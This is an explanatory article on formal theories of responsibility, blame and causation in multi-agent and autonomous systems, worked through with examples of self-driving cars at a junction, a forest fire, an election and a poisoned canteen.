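# Responsibility in multi-agent systems and the assurance of autonomous systems

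## The proposal and the kinds of responsibility it distinguishes

Research on responsibility in multi-agent systems is a branch of computer science with roots in moral philosophy and law. It studies who must answer for an outcome that several people, organisations or machines produced together. In this field, an agent is anything that can choose among actions in a given setting, such as a person, a company or the software that drives a car. A multi-agent system is a group of agents whose choices together determine what happens. Researchers describe such a system in a formal model that lists the agents, what each one knows and can do, and the outcome of every combination of choices. They use the model to compute which agents were responsible for an outcome, in what sense and to what degree.

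*Different Forms of Responsibility in Multiagent Systems* (Yazdanpanah, Gerding and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two self-driving cars, one red and one blue, that approach the same junction on different roads. Each can go forward or stop. Both go forward, and they collide. Nobody was steering, and either car could have prevented the crash by stopping, so blaming one of them settles little. Red may have misjudged blue's speed and so lacked information it needed. One of the cars may have been late with a delivery. A traffic rule may have obliged one of them to give way. All of these facts bear on who was responsible, but in different ways.

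Minor versions of the problem have occurred on public roads. According to ABC30's *3 Waymo self-driving cars in 'standoff' cause traffic jam in San Francisco* (2025), three Waymo driverless taxis blocked a dead-end street on 6 December 2025. Two of them appeared to have hit each other, and the third seemed to have stopped when it sensed them. Alvarez (2026), in *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin*, reported a standoff that began when a Waymo turned right into the wrong lane. One company ran all the cars in San Francisco, while the Austin standoff involved software from two competitors, Waymo and Tesla. This difference matters once the account includes knowledge.

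### Autonomous systems and their assurance

The two cars at the junction are autonomous systems. The University of Southampton's *Southampton based hub to lead UK research on Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* (2020) defines these as technologies that take in information about their surroundings, learn, adapt and make decisions with little or no human control. *New trustworthy autonomous systems projects launched*, from the national research funder UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), has a looser definition that allows for "varying levels of human control". The looser definition suits this subject better because in many of the hard cases control passes back and forth between a person and a machine.

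Assurance is a term from accountancy. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) defines it as the process of "measuring, evaluating and communicating" something about a system, a product or an organisation. The government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) refers to ways to "measure, evaluate and communicate the trustworthiness of AI systems". Measuring means gathering data on how the system works. Evaluating means judging its risks and effects, for instance against benchmarks in a published standard. Communicating can mean producing a report, a dashboard or, eventually, a certificate. The firm that builds the system, the firm that deploys it or an outside specialist can do this work.

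The 2024 guidance lists six sample techniques. Five are assessments or audits, and the other is formal verification, which establishes, often by mathematical proof, that a system satisfies specific requirements. A formal account of responsibility would fit most naturally into formal verification. For example, an engineer can prove or refute, for a model of a car, that at least two components can each stop the car.

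An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. For the red car, the main claim might be that it is acceptably safe on city streets in daylight, and the evidence might include test drives, simulations and proofs about the software. To cover failures, the argument also has to identify who is able, and who is obliged, to act when part of the system fails.

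Much of the work on responsibility developed around a British research programme, Trustworthy Autonomous Systems, into which UK Research and Innovation put £33 million in 2020. According to the University of Southampton's *Centre for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems*, a central Hub at Southampton, Nottingham and King's College London coordinated six research projects, or "nodes". Assurance was one of the programme's criteria from the start. In Horizon's *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub*, the Hub's founders call for systems that satisfy both "objective processes of systematic assurance and certification" and the expectations of users, industry and the public. Vahid Yazdanpanah and most of his co-authors worked at Southampton, and the Hub's grant helped fund two of the three papers that set out their proposal.

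### An agenda for research

In *Responsibility Research for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* (2021), Yazdanpanah, Gerding and colleagues argue that although people agree autonomous systems should be trustworthy, discussing how they ought to behave doesn't help anyone build one unless it comes with instructions. They thought the field lacked an intermediate concept that could cover the concerns of philosophers, lawyers, sociologists and designers and that a computer could also work with. They chose responsibility. The concept is already used in ethics, law and the running of organisations, and logicians had already written formal models of several of its meanings.

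The choice had a precedent in "On Being Responsible" (1992), in which Nicholas Jennings argued that software agents could coordinate their work by reasoning about responsibility. Jennings later co-authored the junction paper.

The group also held that only something with a degree of autonomy can be responsible, so giving machines more autonomy creates more responsibility to keep track of, and new forms of it. One objection comes from the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, who hold that humans must keep "meaningful human control" over relevant decisions and with it the moral responsibility for them. Yazdanpanah and colleagues do not reject this, but reply that people can exercise such control only if they understand which part of the system to take over, and when. Someone has to design the system to make this possible, and the designers are responsible for whether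 they do.

The agenda is organised around the philosopher Ibo van de Poel's distinction between forward-looking and backward-looking responsibility. Forward-looking responsibility means being the one who can, or is assigned to, bring about or prevent something in the future. Backward-looking responsibility is responsibility for an outcome that has already occurred. *Reasoning About Responsibility in Autonomous Systems* (Yazdanpanah, Gerding and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the forward-looking kind with a picnic for which Alice is responsible for transport and Bob for food. If Alice is a self-driving car, whoever assigns the tasks must first check that the car can provide transport, given the conditions and the other agents around it. The 2022 paper is a longer version of the 2021 agenda and groups the same four challenges into reliability, which is forward-looking, and legality, which is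 backward-looking.

The group first proposes to measure a system's resilience by how widely responsibility for each task is spread. For example, if three software agents share a database and only agent A can update a certain value, no agent can correct an error in it when A fails. If two agents can make the update, the system survives the loss of either. Each then has only a partial degree of responsibility for the update, where a degree of responsibility is a number, usually from 0 to 1, that measures how far an agent is responsible. The group concedes in 2022 that this redundancy reduces efficiency somewhat. They also specify that the two agents must be coordinated, since the error would remain if each waited for the other to correct it.

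Coordinating tasks is harder when people and machines take turns. Jennings and others use the phrase "flexible autonomy" for arrangements in which software sometimes acts on its own and sometimes under close human guidance. An aircraft's autopilot is a mature example, and Yazdanpanah and colleagues suggest that a machine with a better view of the situation might sometimes reasonably take over from the human. But then somebody has to be able to tell whose task it was at any given moment. One remedy they consider is "co-active design", in which engineers plan from the outset for teammates to observe, predict and direct one another, and to take over each other's tasks.

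After a harm, it can be clear that a group is responsible but unclear how much responsibility each member bears. The 2021 agenda treats this as one form of responsibility gap, or "void", and illustrates it with an old legal puzzle about two people who separately tamper with a traveller's water. A more modern example is a failed operation in which partly autonomous robots performed some steps alone and surgeons controlled others. Methods from economics can divide the responsibility fairly, but they require too much computation for large groups. The 2022 paper adds that an act can be safe when an agent performs it and still commit the system to a failure much later. Any method of dividing responsibility therefore needs a record of who controlled what, and when.

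The liability challenge starts from the common-law maxim *qui facit per alium, facit per se*, which holds that whoever acts through another does the act himself. It makes an owner responsible for a tool or a servant. The group argues that a judge cannot simply apply the maxim and stop at the owner of a self-driving car, because the car takes no direct instructions. The judge has to consider the passengers or drivers, the manufacturers of key components, the designers of the decision software, and the bodies that run the roads. Prison is also meaningless as a punishment for a machine. And if every crash needs a full human investigation, automated transport will require more lawyers and judges. The group gives no figures for this extra work, so it is hard to say how serious the problem would be.

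The proposal is intended to support courts' decisions, and explicitly not to automate the judiciary. One of its more practical suggestions is that a car need not log everything, because a formal definition of responsibility determines which facts a verdict depends on and therefore which data the car has to record as evidence.

The group's position on whether a machine itself can be liable changed slightly. In 2021 they wrote that any agent with a degree of autonomy should take a degree of blameworthiness. In 2022 they added that they were not proposing to treat an artefact as liable, yet they still gave every autonomous agent involved "a degree of liability" when control is shared. They then listed people and firms, which suggests that the calculation may include machines but that a person or firm would pay.

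From these challenges the group drew three themes for research:

- **Responsibility-aware agents.** Such an agent would have a unit above its ordinary planner. The planner might favour the fastest route, and the extra unit would mark that route down according to the responsibility, and the likely penalty, that the agent would incur if someone came to harm.
- **Conflicts of norms.** A car carries a passenger who urgently needs a hospital. It can keep to the speed limit and risk the passenger's health, or break the limit and endanger others. Or its owner has told it to keep its plans private, and another car needs those plans to avoid a collision. The group proposes software that ranks norms. In 2022 they specified that it should offer several rankings, drawn from different ethical theories, and should not settle on a single one.
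- **Uncertainty.** The agents under judgement have incomplete knowledge, and so does whoever judges them. The group wants to combine logical models with methods that learn norms from observation.

Both papers set out research agendas. The earlier one is a six-page paper from a conference track for "blue sky" ideas, and the later one is a position paper. Neither contains a new formal definition, an implementation or an experiment, so the case for the programme depends on how good the existing models of responsibility are.

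### Four forms of responsibility at one junction

The 2022 paper deliberately favours no single kind of responsibility. The sorting is in the junction paper. There every statement has the shape "A is responsible for φ", where A is an agent or a group of agents and φ is an outcome, a task or a norm. Yazdanpanah and colleagues then distinguish four forms by the conditions that each imposes:

| Form | Ability | Knowledge | Assigned task | Norm |
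|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility (strategic) | yes | – | – | – |
| Blameworthiness | yes | yes | – | – |
| Accountability | yes | yes | yes | – |
| Sanctionability | yes | yes | – | yes |

Strategic responsibility, the weakest form, requires only the power to bring about or prevent an outcome. Before the cars reach the junction, neither can guarantee that both will cross safely, because neither controls the other. Together they can guarantee it if one goes first and the other follows, so the pair is forward-looking responsible for a safe crossing, but neither car is on its own. After the crash, each car is individually responsible because it could have prevented the collision by stopping. Forward-looking responsibility requires that an agent can bring about an outcome whatever the others do, while backward-looking responsibility requires only that it could have prevented the outcome.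 Strategic responsibility does not depend on what the cars knew, what jobs they had or what the law required.

**Knowledge.** An agent is blameworthy only if it also knew enough to avoid the outcome. For a car's software, "knowing" something means only that the information available to it rules out the alternatives. If red could not gauge blue's speed and so could not tell that going forward would end in a crash, red is responsible but perhaps not blameworthy.

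Later, however, the same paper counts both cars as blameworthy, because each could have followed the simple rule of stopping whenever it could not tell whether the other car had already gone. This is not quite the same as the earlier test, which excuses a car that could not foresee the crash. Under the later test, blame depends on whether the car had a safe move it could identify despite what it did not know, and a car with working brakes usually has one. A manufacturer would much prefer the foresight test. The safe-move test is closer to what people expect of a driver in fog, and it is easier to compute because it does not require guessing what the software predicted.

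A group can know something in different ways. Two cars may both know that a plan works and have told each other so, which is common knowledge. Each may know it without being sure that the other does, which the paper calls mutual knowledge. Or each may hold half of the relevant facts, so that they can discover the plan only by pooling them, which is distributed knowledge. Whether a group is to blame for failing to use distributed knowledge depends on whether its members could have communicated. Yazdanpanah and colleagues think it fair to assume that cars from one firm could. On that reasoning, the three Waymos in San Francisco would face a stricter standard as a group than the Waymos and the Cybercab in Austin, whose systems may be incompatible. When cars come from different firms, one also has to allow for garbled messages and lies.

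In this scheme, an agent is accountable for a task if it was given the task, was able to do it, and did not do it. In a second version of the scene, for example, a green car is carrying goods and has a deadline to meet. If it could have arrived in time and did not, it is accountable for the late delivery. The red and blue cars are not accountable in this sense for their crash unless somebody had given them the task of avoiding it. This definition is much narrower than the UK government's, which covers effective oversight and clear lines of answerability across the whole life of an AI system.

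The paper defines accountability by task and ability in its prose, but its summary of the four forms adds knowledge as a condition. The two definitions differ for a courier car that could have met its deadline by taking a side street missing from its map. The car had the task and the ability but not the knowledge, so it is accountable only under the first definition.

Accountability also depends on how tasks are allocated. If an allocator gives a task to an agent that cannot do it, the allocator cannot hold anyone accountable when the task is not done, so the same agent may be accountable under one allocation and not under another. An agent that delegates its task may still have to answer for choosing an unsuitable delegate, while the delegate answers for the failure itself.

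Sanctionability means being open to a penalty for breaking a norm that one could have complied with. A norm is a rule that marks a situation as desirable or undesirable. Suppose that cars must not hit pedestrians, that the penalty is $100,000, and that the blue car hits a pedestrian called Alice. The car owes the money only if it could have avoided her and, on the full definition, was blameworthy for the violation. Norms can also conflict with tasks. If the blue car has to collect a passenger across the junction, waiting for Alice may make it late. The penalty is meant to ensure that hitting her is worse for the car than being late.

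Another example shows that the formal definition can depart far from ordinary judgement. Green hits Alice, and blue passes through the junction; blue would have hit her if green had not done so first. The authors conclude that blue and green are sanctionable as a group, since they could guarantee Alice's safety only by acting together. This correctly describes who had the power to protect Alice, but it is an odd basis for a fine, because blue hit nobody. The authors say that legal use would also need a model of intention, which their four forms lack.

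### Hart's senses, and three conditions from moral philosophy

In *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished four senses of "responsibility" using the example of a drunken sea captain. The captain is responsible for the safety of his ship because that is his job (role responsibility). He gets drunk and loses the ship, so he is responsible for its loss (causal responsibility). Doctors find him sane and therefore responsible for his actions (capacity responsibility). A court holds him responsible and punishes him (liability responsibility).

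Two of Hart's senses closely resemble two of the four forms. Role responsibility covers the tasks and duties attached to a position, and an agent is accountable when it neglects one of them. Sanctionability is close to a formal version of liability. In their 2022 agenda, Yazdanpanah and colleagues call an agent liable when it is responsible for violating a regulative norm, such as a speed limit. Capacity fits blameworthiness less well, because blameworthiness depends on whether an agent had a particular piece of information on a particular occasion, whereas Hart's doctors wanted to know whether the captain could understand and control his conduct at all. Causal responsibility is not a separate form in the scheme. An agent can be strategically responsible for an outcome, and even blameworthy for it, merely because it could have prevented it.

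The omission stands out against the account of moral responsibility that the philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees published in 2012. Dastani and Yazdanpanah (2022), in *Responsibility of AI Systems*, take over its three conditions. To be responsible for an outcome,

1. the agent must be autonomous, act intentionally and be able to tell right from wrong;
2. there must be a causal relation between the agent's action and the outcome;
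3. the agent must have had a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise.

The four forms are strongest on the opportunity to do otherwise, because ability is the only thing they all require. Dastani and Yazdanpanah test this requirement on another version of the junction, in which a building hides Alice from the blue car as it turns right. If the blue car's brakes have failed and barriers line both sides of the road, its driving software has no alternative, and holding the software responsible would be unjustified, even though it can still decide to brake. If the blue car could have turned left but had no way of knowing that Alice was there, its ignorance may excuse it too. That excuse is weaker if it could have got this information from the red car, which had a clear view, or from a camera on the building.

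The word "reasonable" is vague. Suppose the manufacturer designed blue always to put its passengers' safety first, so that it never treats swerving into a roadblock as an option. Dastani and Yazdanpanah ask whether blue then had an alternative. They don't settle the question, but they doubt that such a design could fully excuse the car. They are right, because otherwise a maker could excuse its cars in advance by giving them narrow preferences. A traffic law against leaving the road at that spot would be a better excuse, since the car's maker did not write it, but such a law may also provide for violations and merely set a penalty for them.

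The condition about agency is the hardest for a machine to meet. Every calculation at the junction requires only that a car's software choose between going and stopping, and none of the four forms tests whether it can tell right from wrong. Dastani and Yazdanpanah interpret the condition as a requirement to model what an agent knows, what it prefers and which norms it is aware of. This makes the condition workable but also changes it, because software can store a record of norms and penalties without understanding why hitting Alice is bad. So when a program derives "blue is blameworthy", the statement describes what blue could have done with the information it had. It gives a court or an engineer a reason to look at blue's designers, but it does not by itself show moral fault in anything.

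For the causal relation, Dastani and Yazdanpanah divide the existing formal models into two families. Agent-oriented models start from what individuals and groups had the power to do, as the junction paper does. Event-oriented models start from what happened and work out which events caused the outcome. In the case where the green car hits Alice and the blue car would have, a model of power puts both cars in the responsible group, and only an account of causation can explain how their actions differed.

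## Responsibility as causation

Under the but-for test, one of the most common legal tests of causation, an act caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. The green car hit Alice and put her in hospital, and the blue car did not hit her, but neither car counts as a cause under this test. If green had stopped, blue would have hit her, and if blue had stopped, green would still have hit her.

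An agent is causally responsible for an outcome if its action was a cause of it, whatever the agent knew or intended. Applying this idea requires a definition of "cause" that works in cases like Alice's. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl gave the most influential formal definition in *Causes and Explanations* (2005), and most numerical measures of causal responsibility build on it.

### Causal models and actual causes

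A structural causal model describes a situation with variables and equations. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, builds one for a forest fire. Three variables record whether lightning struck, whether an arsonist dropped a match and whether the forest burned, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. If either source alone can start the fire, the equation is fire = max(lightning, match). If the wood is so wet that the fire needs both, the equation is fire = min(lightning, match).

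The modeller also decides what to take as given. The factors that determine whether lightning strikes or the arsonist drops the match are "exogenous" variables, whose values are set outside the model. The equations determine the values of the other variables, called "endogenous", and only these can be causes. Oxygen is not a cause of the fire in this model because no endogenous variable represents it.

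An equation here works like an assignment in a computer program. Setting the match to 1 sets the fire to 1, but if a volcano starts the fire, the match is unaffected. To find out what would have happened without the match, the modeller makes an intervention, replacing the equation for the match with match = 0 and solving again with every other equation unchanged. Halpern argues that it is not circular to define causation with causal equations, because the equations state only the effects of interventions. People mostly agree on those effects, and deciding which events caused a particular fire is a separate question.

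When lightning and match are both present and either would do, the but-for test again finds no cause. Halpern and Pearl get round this by testing for dependence under a contingency, meaning that the modeller may hold some other variables at chosen values, including values they did not actually have. An event is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. The event and the outcome both happened.
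2. Under some contingency, the outcome depends on the event. The contingency must not do the event's work for it: with the event as it was, the outcome must still occur, even if the modeller puts variables on the path between the two back to their actual values.
3. The event contains nothing superfluous. Dropping a match and sneezing is not a cause of the fire, because dropping the match is enough.

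If the arsonist had not dropped the match, the fire would have depended on the lightning, so the lightning is a cause. By the same reasoning, the match is a cause. When the wood is wet and the fire needs both, each is also a cause, by the plain but-for test. The definition therefore gives the same answer for two different fires, and telling them apart requires a number.

### The degree of responsibility

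In *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), Chockler and Halpern define an event's degree of responsibility for an outcome. The degree is 0 if the event is not a cause. If it is a cause, the degree is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the outcome depend on the event. For example, suppose a forest burns after a lightning strike and a dropped match. In a dry forest, where either could start the fire, the lightning has degree 1/2 because the fire would depend on it only if the match were removed. In a wet forest, where the fire needs both, the lightning has degree 1.

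Their main example is an election with eleven voters, which Mr B wins 11–0. One voter switching sides would not have changed the result. But if five others had also switched, the vote would have been 6–5 without that voter's switch, and any one of B's remaining supporters could have overturned it. So k is 5, and each voter's degree of responsibility for B's victory is 1/6. If he had won 1001–0, it would be 1/501. If B wins 6–5, each of his six voters is decisive and gets 1, while the five who voted against him get 0.

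The degree of responsibility measures how close an act came to being decisive. Six voters can each have a degree of 1, so the degrees are not shares, and a court could not use them directly to split a bill. Friedenberg and Halpern later used the same kind of model to divide a group's blame among its members. Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name, and that the measure ignores how many others were equally decisive. The only voter in a 1–0 election has a degree of 1, and so does each winning voter in a 100–99 election. This may not be a defect for an engineer. A component with a degree of 1 for the system's correct working is a single point of failure. If three components have a degree of 1/3 each, the system can survive the loss of any two.

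Chockler and Halpern also suggest weighting the variables, but their example is wrong. One person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on a porch and another dumps 100. The porch can bear 999 pounds, so it collapses. They give each person a degree of responsibility of 1/2 and propose weights so that the first gets more. But the porch would have held either load alone, so both acts were decisive, and the paper's own definition gives each person a degree of 1, with or without weights. The idea works for a porch that can bear only 50 pounds, where either load is enough to collapse it. The unweighted degrees are then 1/2 each, and weighting by pounds changes them to 0.9 and 0.1.

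### Blame as expected responsibility

The degree of responsibility assumes that all the facts are known. To allow for ignorance, Chockler and Halpern define a degree of blame. For each situation that the agent considered possible before it acted, they multiply the agent's degree of responsibility by the probability it gave to that situation, then add up the results. The degree of blame is therefore the responsibility that the agent should have expected to bear, given what it believed.

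Ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, who dies. One rifle holds live bullets and the other nine hold blanks, and no marksman knows which kind he has. The man with the live bullets has degree of responsibility 1, and the others have 0. But each thinks he has one chance in ten of firing the fatal shot, so each has a degree of blame of 1/10 × 1 + 9/10 × 0 = 1/10. Degree of blame is therefore a graded measure, unlike the yes-or-no blameworthiness of the junction paper.

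The degree of blame depends on which beliefs go into the sum. Dastani and Yazdanpanah describe them as the knowledge of whoever is assigning the responsibility. The 2004 definition uses the beliefs of the agent that acted, although the formula works with any set of beliefs. Chockler and Halpern discuss a doctor whose patient dies because a drug is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. If the doctor had no idea of this, his blame is 0 based on the beliefs he had, but high based on the beliefs he would have had if he had read the literature and taken the patient's blood pressure. One can also use what he believed after the death. Hart and the legal scholar Tony Honoré found legal theories that favour each of these three sets of beliefs.

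The difference can have financial consequences. Suppose that when Joe sprays his cornfield, his neighbour Glenn's risk of catching a cold rises from 20% to 30%, and that a cold costs Glenn $300. Before Glenn falls ill, the spraying costs him $30 on average. Once he has caught a cold, there is a one in three chance that he would have avoided it without the spray, since the spray accounts for 10 of the 30 percentage points of risk. Joe's degree of blame is then 1/3, and the damage attributable to him is $100.

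An agent's actual beliefs are a poor basis for assigning blame to machines. A marksman who is certain that he has blanks gets a degree of blame of 0 even if he fires the live round. Similarly, driving software that was wrongly certain that the road was empty would get a lower degree of blame than software that was uncertain and drove on. Using the beliefs that the agent ought to have had avoids this problem, but someone has to set that standard because the formula does not provide it.

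### The canteen, modelled twice

The old puzzle about the traveller's water shows how much verdicts about causation depend on the model. *Automated Verification of Accountability in Security Protocols* (2018) credits the case to McLaughlin and uses a version of it to test verdicts about computer protocols. A man crossing the desert has two enemies. One poisons the water in his canteen. The other, unaware of this, shoots a hole in the canteen before the man can drink, and the water drains out. The man dies of thirst. Under the but-for test, neither enemy caused the death, since either act alone would have killed him.

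The simplest model has three variables and one equation, death = poisoned or emptied. It has the same form as the dry forest example. Poisoning the water and emptying the canteen are both causes, because the death would depend on either act if the other had not happened. Since that dependence requires one change in each case, each enemy has a degree of responsibility of 1/2.

We can add two variables for how the man died. He takes in poison if the water is poisoned and nobody has emptied the canteen, and he goes thirsty if somebody has emptied it. He dies if either happens. Emptying the canteen is still a cause of his death. To show that poisoning the water is also a cause, we would suppose that nobody had emptied the canteen, so that his death depends on the poison. But Halpern and Pearl's second condition lets us set "takes in poison" back to its actual value, which is no, and a man with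 a full canteen and no poison in his body survives. The poisoning therefore fails the test, and the poisoner's degree of responsibility is 0.

The shooter's degree of responsibility is less certain. If we may hold fixed that the man took in no poison, his death depends on the emptying with no other change, and the shooter's degree is 1. But this requires imagining that a man in the desert with a full canteen of poisoned water takes in no poison. A modeller who finds this too far-fetched has to remove the poisoning instead, which is one change and brings the shooter's degree back to 1/2. Chockler and Halpern find the same two answers for their equivalent example, in which two children throw rocks at a bottle and the first rock breaks it.

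The order of events also matters. If the man drank before the shot, the cause is the poisoning, not the emptying. In *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026), a toxicology report settles which it was, because cyanide in the body points to the poisoner and its absence points to the shooter. Halpern and Pearl generalize from such cases that a model can support the claim that one act rather than another was the cause only if it has a variable whose value depends on which act it was. Lawyers already reason this way when they show that the bullet entered from the left.

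The green and blue cars are in the same position as the shooter and the poisoner. If the model represents only that Alice is hurt when either car goes forward, each car is 1/2 responsible. If it also has a variable for which car struck her, only green is a cause. Dastani and Yazdanpanah overlook this difference between models when they say that the causal approach would hold both red and blue 1/2 responsible in a case where both drive towards Alice and blue hits her first. That result comes from the coarser model, which the causal approach does not require.

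Whether something counts as a cause can depend even on the range of values a variable is allowed to take. Halpern takes from the legal scholar Richard Wright an example in which 14 units of effluent are enough to cause an injury. One defendant discharged 15 units and the other 13. If the first defendant could only switch the flow on or off, the second defendant's 13 units are not a cause. If the first could have discharged, say, 4 units, the 13 units are a cause, because the injury would have depended on them in that case. Here the modeller can at least appeal to a fact about what controls the first defendant had.

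Other modelling choices are harder to justify. Suppose an engineer flips a railway switch, sending a train down the right-hand track instead of the left, and the tracks rejoin before the train arrives. Flipping the switch is not a cause of the arrival if the model has one variable for which track the train took, but it is a cause if each track has its own variable, because the left-hand track might have been blocked. Halpern and Pearl accept both verdicts because the second model describes tracks that can fail separately. They give some guidelines for choosing variables but no general theory, and they grant that "ultimately, the choice of model is a subjective one".

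As a remedy, Halpern later ranks situations by how normal they are and admits only contingencies at least as normal as what happened. In one example, an assassin decides against poisoning a man's coffee, a bodyguard puts in an antidote anyway, and the man survives. The equations have the same form as those for the dry forest, so on their own, they make the antidote a cause of his survival. Once poisoning someone's coffee counts as abnormal, the antidote is no longer a cause. Halpern admits that a modeller could abuse the ranking to remove any unwelcome cause, but he answers that statistics, conventions and law constrain it. For example, a seat belt weaker than the legal standard can be a cause of a death, but if a belt that met the standard broke under extreme force, courts would attribute the death to the circumstances.

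He sees the dependence on a model as a strength, since people can then argue about which model describes the world better. When a drunk 18-year-old dies on a sharp bend, a road engineer and a politician can each build a model they can learn from. This defence is good when the aim is to learn from an accident, but weaker when the aim is to decide who pays. The green car's manufacturer would prefer the model that gives each car a responsibility of 1/2, and the blue car's manufacturer would prefer the one that gives the blue car 0. The manufacturers would have to agree on the variables before the crash, and the cars would have to record them.

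### The NESS test

The main rival to this approach is the NESS test ("necessary element of a sufficient set"), which Wright developed in tort law, building on Hart and Honoré. A condition is a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that actually held and were together sufficient for the outcome, but would not have been sufficient without it. The test does not depend on whether the outcome would have occurred without the condition. In the dry forest, lightning alone is a sufficient set, and so is the match, so both are causes. In the 11–0 election, any six votes are sufficient and five are not, so every voter is a cause. Halpern and Pearl's definition gives the same results in both cases.

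Halpern objects that nobody had defined "sufficient". In one example, Claire poisons Pamela's tea and Pamela drinks it, but David shoots her dead before the poison can work. Poisoned tea that somebody drinks seems sufficient for a death, which would make Claire a cause. Wright replies that the poison would be a cause only if Pamela had been alive when it took effect. Halpern argues that this condition adds nothing to the set's sufficiency, since Pamela dies whether or not she lives that long. And if Wright can add this condition, it is unclear why he should not also add her lack of immunity or the absence of an antidote.

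Beckers (2020), in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, removes much of this difficulty by borrowing the equations. Each equation stands for one or more causal laws. A set of conditions is sufficient for a variable's value if, given the background, it fixes that value through the variable's own equation, whatever the other variables do. A cause then leads to its outcome through a chain of such steps. This version of the test gives the same results for the canteen as Halpern and Pearl's definition. In the simple model, each act is sufficient by itself, so both are causes. In the finer model, the emptying leads to thirst and the thirst to death, while the poisoning starts no such chain because the man drank no poison. Since the result depends on the model, a court that adopted the NESS test would still have to choose its variables.

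The two approaches disagree in some cases. Beckers gives one as a set of equations, which could describe an alarm. The alarm rings if the main circuit is live and someone presses the button, or if the backup is on. The backup comes on exactly when the main circuit is dead. In this case, the main circuit is dead, someone presses the button, and the alarm rings. On the standard Halpern-Pearl definition, pressing the button is a cause, because it would have made a difference if the circuit had been live. On the NESS test it is not a cause, which is surely right, because the backup alone made the alarm ring.

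The NESS test can also give implausible results. Suppose that green stops for Alice and blue then hits her. Because green stopped, it did not hit her, and this was a necessary element of the conditions under which blue did. The test therefore counts green's stopping as a cause of her injury. Beckers finds the same problem in the version with two children and a bottle, where one child's decision not to throw counts as a cause of the breakage, and he calls this result unacceptable. His amended test also requires that some alternative act would not have led to the same outcome by the same route or by part of it. If green had gone forward, Alice's injury would have come about by part of the same route, which runs through whether green hit her, so green's stopping is no longer a cause.

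Researchers keep proposing new definitions of this kind. In *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, Beckers (2021) derived twelve more by combining several formal definitions of causal sufficiency with two interpretations of necessity. He argued that examples alone had failed to produce a consensus, so he tested the definitions on examples only after deriving them. The disagreement is a smaller problem for crash investigators than it may seem, because the two main approaches agree on the fire, the election and both versions of the canteen once the model is fixed.

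### Plans, costs and games

Deciding whether an event is a cause is NP-complete even in models with only yes-or-no variables, so no known method is fast in every case. The problem is harder when variables can take more values, and computing degrees of responsibility or blame requires solving several such problems.

*Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans* (Alechina, Halpern and Logan, 2020) translates a team plan into structural equations, then uses them to compute who caused its failure and each agent's degree of responsibility and blame. For many plans of interest, the computing time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, so it stays manageable for larger teams. This is an important exception to the general difficulty of computing responsibility. In the paper's picnic example, the plan fails if either the transport or the food is missing. If only the transport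 is missing, Alice's degree of responsibility is 1. If both are missing, she and Bob each have a degree of 1/2, because the failure would depend on her only if the food were restored.

Giving Alice a lower number because Bob also failed may seem lenient, and neither number reflects how hard it would have been for her to turn up. Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner account for this difficulty in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018). For each alternative to what the agent did, they take how much less likely the agent believed it would have made the outcome, then reduce that figure according to how much more the alternative would have cost, on a scale the assessor chooses. Suppose blue is certain to hit Alice if it turns right and certain to miss her if it swerves into a roadblock, and the swerve costs 40 more on a scale where an extra cost of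 100 would excuse anything. If blue turns right, its blameworthiness is 1 × (100 − 40)/100 = 0.6. If it could have stopped at no extra cost, its blameworthiness would be 1.

They define intention separately. Roughly, an agent intended an effect if it would have had no reason to prefer its action to another had the effect been guaranteed anyway. A driver who hits Alice while turning right to reach a hospital did not intend to hit her, because he would still have turned right if her injury had been guaranteed anyway. Applying the definition requires knowing the agent's preferences as well as its beliefs. An investigator may be able to obtain these for software with an explicit objective, but rarely for people.

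More recent work connects causal models to games in which agents choose actions step by step and their joint choices determine what happens next. *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems* (Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani, 2025) gives a procedure for turning a causal model into such a game. The modeller marks which variables belong to agents, the values of those variables become the agents' possible actions, and the model's equations determine who moves when.

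Their example is a car with a distracted driver, a braking assistant and an obstacle detector. The detector signals an obstacle ahead, the assistant brakes, and there is no collision. In the causal model, the signal and the braking are both but-for causes of the safe outcome. In the game, the driver and the detector move first and the assistant moves second, because its equation depends on theirs. The detector could have brought about a crash by staying silent, provided that the other two still followed their equations.

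Kerkhove and colleagues present this as a general equivalence: a group's actions caused an outcome exactly when the group had a strategy to prevent it, given that everyone else acted according to the causal model. They use a later version of Halpern and Pearl's definition, in which contingencies may hold variables only at their actual values. Under this definition, when either of two acts would have been enough, as in the dry forest or the simple canteen, the cause is the pair of acts, not either act alone, which suits an analysis of groups. The case of green and blue needs more care, because if green had stopped and blue had followed its equation, blue would have hit Alice. Green counts as a cause only if one also holds fixed the fact that blue did not hit her.

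Kerkhove and colleagues mention two similar approaches. Baier and colleagues relate strategies only to but-for causes, while Hammond and colleagues add payoffs to study what rational agents would do. Combining causes and strategies lets researchers use one model to determine both what an agent caused and what it could have prevented. However, the game grows with the full table of the equations' values, and each additional yes-or-no variable at least doubles that table.

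### What a causal model leaves out

Dastani and Yazdanpanah's main objection to event-oriented models is that these models connect events without representing the agents behind them. A variable records that blue turned right, but the model omits that blue chose to, what it knew and wanted, and which traffic rules applied. Kerkhove and colleagues assign each variable to an agent, but Dastani and Yazdanpanah reply that this still leaves out the reasons for the agent's choice.

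The objection is only partly right about knowledge. The degree of blame, as Chockler and Halpern defined it, does depend on the acting agent's beliefs. But it applies to one agent at a time and cannot express a group's common or distributed knowledge. The ranking of situations by normality can account for norms, but it gives the modeller more discretion.

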